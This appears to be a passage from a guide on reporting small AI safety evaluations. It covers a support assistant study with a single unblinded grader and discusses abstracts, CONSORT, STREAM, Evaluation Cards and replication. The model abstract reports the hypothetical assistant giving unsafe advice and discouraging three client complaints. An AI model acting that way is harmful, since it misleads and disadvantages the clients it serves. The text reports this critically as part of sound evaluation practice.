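Many people will read only the abstract, so any limitation that could overturn the main conclusion belongs there as well as in the limitations section. For the support assistant, the abstract should include the interval and the fact that the only grader wrote the new instructions and knew which version produced each reply. The machine translation of two conversations can be mentioned later in the report, because it could hardly change the result.

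An abstract can easily leave out an important limitation. Vera Pichardo's abstract gives the sample sizes, identifies the pre-registered experiment and reports that one language model scored 87%. It doesn't mention that a single researcher set all the correct ratings, which Pichardo calls the most significant limitation in the paper itself. Someone who read only the abstract would take the 87% as ordinary accuracy.

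Medicine has a formal list of what abstracts should report. *CONSORT 2010 statement* (Eldridge, Chan and colleagues, 2016) extends the main guideline for reporting randomised trials to *pilot trials*, which test whether a larger trial is feasible. The title should include the word "pilot" or "feasibility". The abstract should give the registration number, the number of participants analysed in each group, the uncertainty of the results, and whether the people assessing the outcomes knew who was in which group. Abstracts in medical journals are typically around 300 words, so these details don't take much space.

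A suitable title for the report on the support assistant would be "New safety instructions for a support assistant: a preliminary randomised comparison with one unblinded grader", which is clumsy but hard to misread.

### How well researchers describe their graders

In natural language processing, *annotation* means labelling or rating text, which includes grading a model's output. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined how papers published in the field's main venues between 2018 and 2025 described this work. They found 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers.

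| Detail | Share of tasks that report it |
|---|---|
| Where the annotators came from | 90.4% |
| Annotators' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items | 86.0% |
| Annotation guidelines released | 34.1% |
| Annotators' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Annotators' training | 18.7% |

Readers can usually find out who did the grading and how much there was, but much less often what the graders had to do or how they prepared. A step may have happened even if the paper doesn't mention it, and Kunilovskaya and colleagues treat a missing detail only as a gap in reporting.

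The researchers used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to extract these details. On 41 papers that people had also coded, its average agreement with the final human codes was 0.61 (Krippendorff's alpha), about the same as between two people (0.59). Agreement was better on training (0.69) than on whether a paper's guidelines had been released (0.43), so the 34.1% for guidelines is less certain than the 18.7% for training. The true rates could also be lower, because they searched titles and abstracts for terms such as "human evaluation", which favours papers that feature their graders prominently.

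Papers that used people to evaluate a model's output consistently gave less detail than papers that used them to build a dataset, and more often left out recruitment, pay, training and quality control. Kunilovskaya and colleagues suggest that authors may often grade the outputs themselves without reporting it. A small safety study is also a model evaluation, so an investigator who copies the usual format is likely to leave out the same details.

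They found that between 2018–2021 and 2022–2025, the share of tasks with a reported total number of annotators rose from 49.5% to 68.4%, but the share with a reported number of people judging each item fell from 68.9% to 63.2%. The second number is especially relevant to single-grader studies, because a study that reports only a total of five graders may still have had just one person read each reply.

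Kunilovskaya and colleagues also score each task on how many of the applicable details its authors reported. They don't penalise single-annotator tasks for lacking an agreement figure, which is fair because nobody could calculate one. But a one-person study could therefore get full marks without warning readers that its reliability is unknown.

#### What the 2022 checklist changed

In 2022 the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the conferences in the sample, introduced a checklist that asks authors about their data, annotation and ethics. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence that the checklist immediately and substantially improved reporting. Reporting scores had been rising since 2018, went up modestly in 2022 and then grew more slowly than before.

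Some details did become more common. The share of tasks with released guidelines rose from 20.1% before 2022 to 39.8% afterwards, and the share with reported training rose from 12.9% to 21.0%. But reporting was already improving, so the checklist may only have formalised what authors were starting to do. It was based on a checklist that NeurIPS, another major conference, had introduced a year earlier. Changes in opposite directions could also offset each other in averages across many kinds of study.

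Model evaluations, which are less well documented, became much more common after 2022. That increase can't fully explain the slowdown, because the slowdown also occurred among dataset papers. The study had no comparison group without a checklist, so it can't show that the checklist did nothing. Scores at the three largest conferences became more alike after 2022, and the checklist may have contributed to that.

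A checklist won't do much for a small team if nobody compares the answers with the report. An author can tick "we describe our graders" after writing one vague sentence. The evidence from medicine is more encouraging. Eldridge and colleagues cite several studies in which adopting the CONSORT guideline improved reporting. This may be partly because CONSORT's checklist has a column for the page where each item appears, so an editor can look it up. A small team without an editor can publish its completed checklist, with page numbers, so that readers can check it.

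A checklist completed after a study can't replace a plan. Carro and colleagues warn that factsheets written after an evaluation can cover up questionable practices and give "a false sense of quality".

### Choosing a reporting standard

A small team could adopt an existing standard instead of writing its own. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), the newest option here, combines published information about AI models and benchmarks into standard records and shows readers what is missing, but doesn't give a pass or fail.

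| Standard | Registration | Graders | Main gap for a one-person study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation Cards (Reuel and colleagues) | A field for a link to the registration | How the scoring works, including the settings of a model grader | Designed for benchmark scores, not for conversations with one assistant |
| STREAM (McCaslin and colleagues) | Whether the evaluators fixed their thresholds, and the results that would disprove their conclusion, in advance | Number, qualifications, affiliation, recruitment, blinding and agreement | Nothing on deviations from a registered plan |
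| Canadian guidance (ISED) | Nothing | The rubric and any conflicts of interest | Nothing on the number of graders or their agreement |
| CONSORT for pilot trials (Eldridge and colleagues) | Registration number, access to the plan, and changes with reasons | Whether they knew which group each participant was in | Nothing on the number of graders or their agreement |

Reuel and colleagues applied their format to 635 benchmarks. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of its documentation, and the registration field was empty for all of them. Some may still have been registered, because software fills in most of the fields from existing sources, which may not record links to registrations. The format leaves decisions made during an evaluation to linked registries, so a small team would still need a separate registration.

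STREAM is the most detailed on graders. It scores a report 1, 0.5 or 0 on each of 28 criteria. McCaslin and colleagues assess only the quality of the reporting, so a badly designed evaluation can score well if the report describes it fully. A report that states it had one grader could earn full marks for describing its graders. The criterion on agreement between graders fits such a report less well, because it is written for two or more. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares STREAM with three AI developers' reports that predate it. Readers can use the criteria on a smaller study in the same way, although many of the criteria won't apply.

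The CONSORT extension for pilot trials is the strongest of the checklists on registration, but it is meant for trials that precede a larger one. Eldridge and colleagues advise against using a pilot trial to test formally whether a treatment works, because it will usually be too small. The support assistant study is a test of this kind, so the investigator can borrow the checklist but shouldn't call the study a pilot.

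In a one-person study, readers most need to know whether the grader has a stake in the system. The Canadian guidance comes closest to covering this, because it tells evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer. A sensible checklist would combine CONSORT's items on registration and abstracts, STREAM's items on graders and the Canadian guidance on disclosing conflicts of interest.

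### A model abstract and limitations paragraph

The abstract opens with the sentence that the investigator drafted before launch for an inconclusive result, slightly adapted.

> **Abstract.** We could not tell whether new safety instructions changed how often our support assistant gives unsafe advice. We randomly assigned 80 client conversations to the old or the new instructions, 40 to each. One investigator, who wrote the new instructions and knew which version produced each reply, graded all 80. Unsafe advice, our registered primary dimension, occurred in 10 of 40 conversations (25%) under the old instructions and 4 of 40 (10%) under the new ones. The 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 31 percentage points to a rise of 2. We found no disclosure of personal data in 40 conversations under the new instructions, so a rate above about 7% is unlikely. We registered the plan publicly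 one week before launch. **Limitations.** Nobody else graded any conversation, so we could not measure how reliable the grades are. The investigator hoped the new instructions would work, and biased grading alone could explain the difference. The interval does not account for grading errors. The provider updated the model after 28 conversations per version. While grading, the investigator noticed that the assistant had discouraged three complaints, all under the new instructions, a harm our plan did not cover. This result is preliminary and should not be the only basis for deciding whether to keep the new instructions.

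### Checking the report

A reader can check this report in about half an hour. Checking the wording last helps, because by then the reader knows what the data can support.

A reader checking the report can start by comparing the time stamp on the registry entry itself with the launch date. The abstract gives a gap of one week. If the entry has several versions, the reader can also check what changed and whether the investigator had started grading by then.

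The next step is to copy the list of dimensions from the registration and tick off each one in the report. The abstract covers only unsafe advice and disclosure of personal data, so the results table has to include the other three. The registration should also name unsafe advice as the primary dimension and define it the same way the report does.

The next thing to check is who graded the conversations. Here it was one person with a stake in the result, and a few wrong grades could have produced the whole difference between the versions. The reader can't tell whether this happened, but can ask the organisation to have someone else regrade the stored conversations without knowing which version produced each one.

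A reader can check a report by recalculating the interval from the counts, using the formula in the registration, and applying the registered rule to it. This is impossible if the report gives only percentages.

The last step is to compare the first and last sentences of the abstract with the interval. The investigator's opening sentence matches the interval, but "The new instructions show promise in reducing unsafe advice" would not match it.

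The model report passes these checks, but the evidence in it is still weak. Good reporting only lets readers see how weak it is.

#### Which faults matter most

Some faults make a conclusion less certain, while others leave it without support. Even then, part of the report may still be useful.

| Fault | Effect on the conclusion | What readers can still use |
|---|---|---|
| One grader and no reliability figure | Lowers confidence | The counts, as one person's judgement |
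| A secondary dimension is missing | Lowers confidence, especially if the change could have made that dimension worse | The result for the primary dimension |
| The organisation withholds the rubric without giving a reason | Lowers confidence | The counts, though readers can't tell exactly what the grader counted as unsafe |
| The investigator chose the primary dimension after seeing the results | Voids any confirmatory claim | The counts, as an exploratory finding |
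| The conclusion contradicts the interval | Voids the conclusion as written | The interval |
| The grader missed most of the planted unsafe conversations | Voids any conclusion about how common unsafe advice is | Individual unsafe replies |
| A software fault gave every client the old instructions | Voids the comparison | The results for the old version |

The severity of a grader's conflict of interest is harder to judge. The conflict lowers confidence a great deal when a few grades could change the answer, as they could here. It doesn't void the conclusion, because the grades may be correct and blind regrading could confirm them. The problem is worse if the investigator hid their role in building the system and a reader discovered it elsewhere, because the reader would have reason to doubt everything else that only the investigator can vouch for.

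Individual replies survive most of these faults, because readers can judge a quoted reply for themselves.

### When "preliminary" is informative

Calling a study "preliminary" is useful if readers can tell from it what is missing. In the model report, the limitations paragraph lists the single grader and the unmeasured reliability, and the last sentence is a warning against basing a decision on this study alone.

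Calling a study "preliminary" is just an excuse if nothing else in the report reflects it. "Preliminary results show that the assistant is safe" makes a full-strength claim and adds "preliminary" to deflect criticism. The word is also just an excuse if the organisation gives every client the new instructions because of the study, with no plan to test them again. Medicine has the same problem with the word "pilot". *Introducing the CONSORT extension to pilot trials* describes studies that were called pilots because they were small or took place in a single centre, with no clear intention of going on to a main study.

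As a safeguard, Eldridge and colleagues recommend that researchers report any criteria they set in advance for going on to a larger trial, along with what the pilot means for that trial. The support assistant's investigator could register a rule such as "If the result is inconclusive, we will run a larger study within six months." Readers could then check whether the larger study took place.

An early study can also improve the method. In one example from Eldridge and colleagues, researchers were comparing early surgery with standard care. After 11 patients, they realised that the standard-care group was also getting early surgery, because everyone had received faster medical clearance. They changed the procedure so that only patients assigned to early surgery were cleared faster, and reported why.

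#### What replication would remove the label

Two people who had no part in writing the instructions could regrade the same 80 conversations blind. That would remove most of the doubt about the investigator's bias, but the interval would still be wide. If the same unblinded investigator graded more conversations, the interval would narrow but the bias would remain.

To drop the label, the organisation needs new conversations and new graders. It should register the study with the same primary dimension and rubric, collect the roughly 200 conversations per version needed to detect a fall from 20% to 10%, and have two blinded graders score them independently.

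That would be enough for a claim about this assistant. A claim that such instructions work in general would need another organisation to test them with its own assistant and clients. Independent repetition is rare even for standard benchmarks. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the model-benchmark combinations in their collection had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases, although they may have tested under different conditions.

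The organisation could drop the label if the replication either confirmed the improvement or showed that any difference was smaller than the equivalence margin, since either result would be a clear answer.

The provider may retire the language model before a replication is finished. The organisation would then have to test the instructions on the new model, which its clients will be using, and the result for the old model would stay preliminary. If the organisation has to decide before a replication is finished, it should record that it relied on a preliminary result and set a date for checking the decision.
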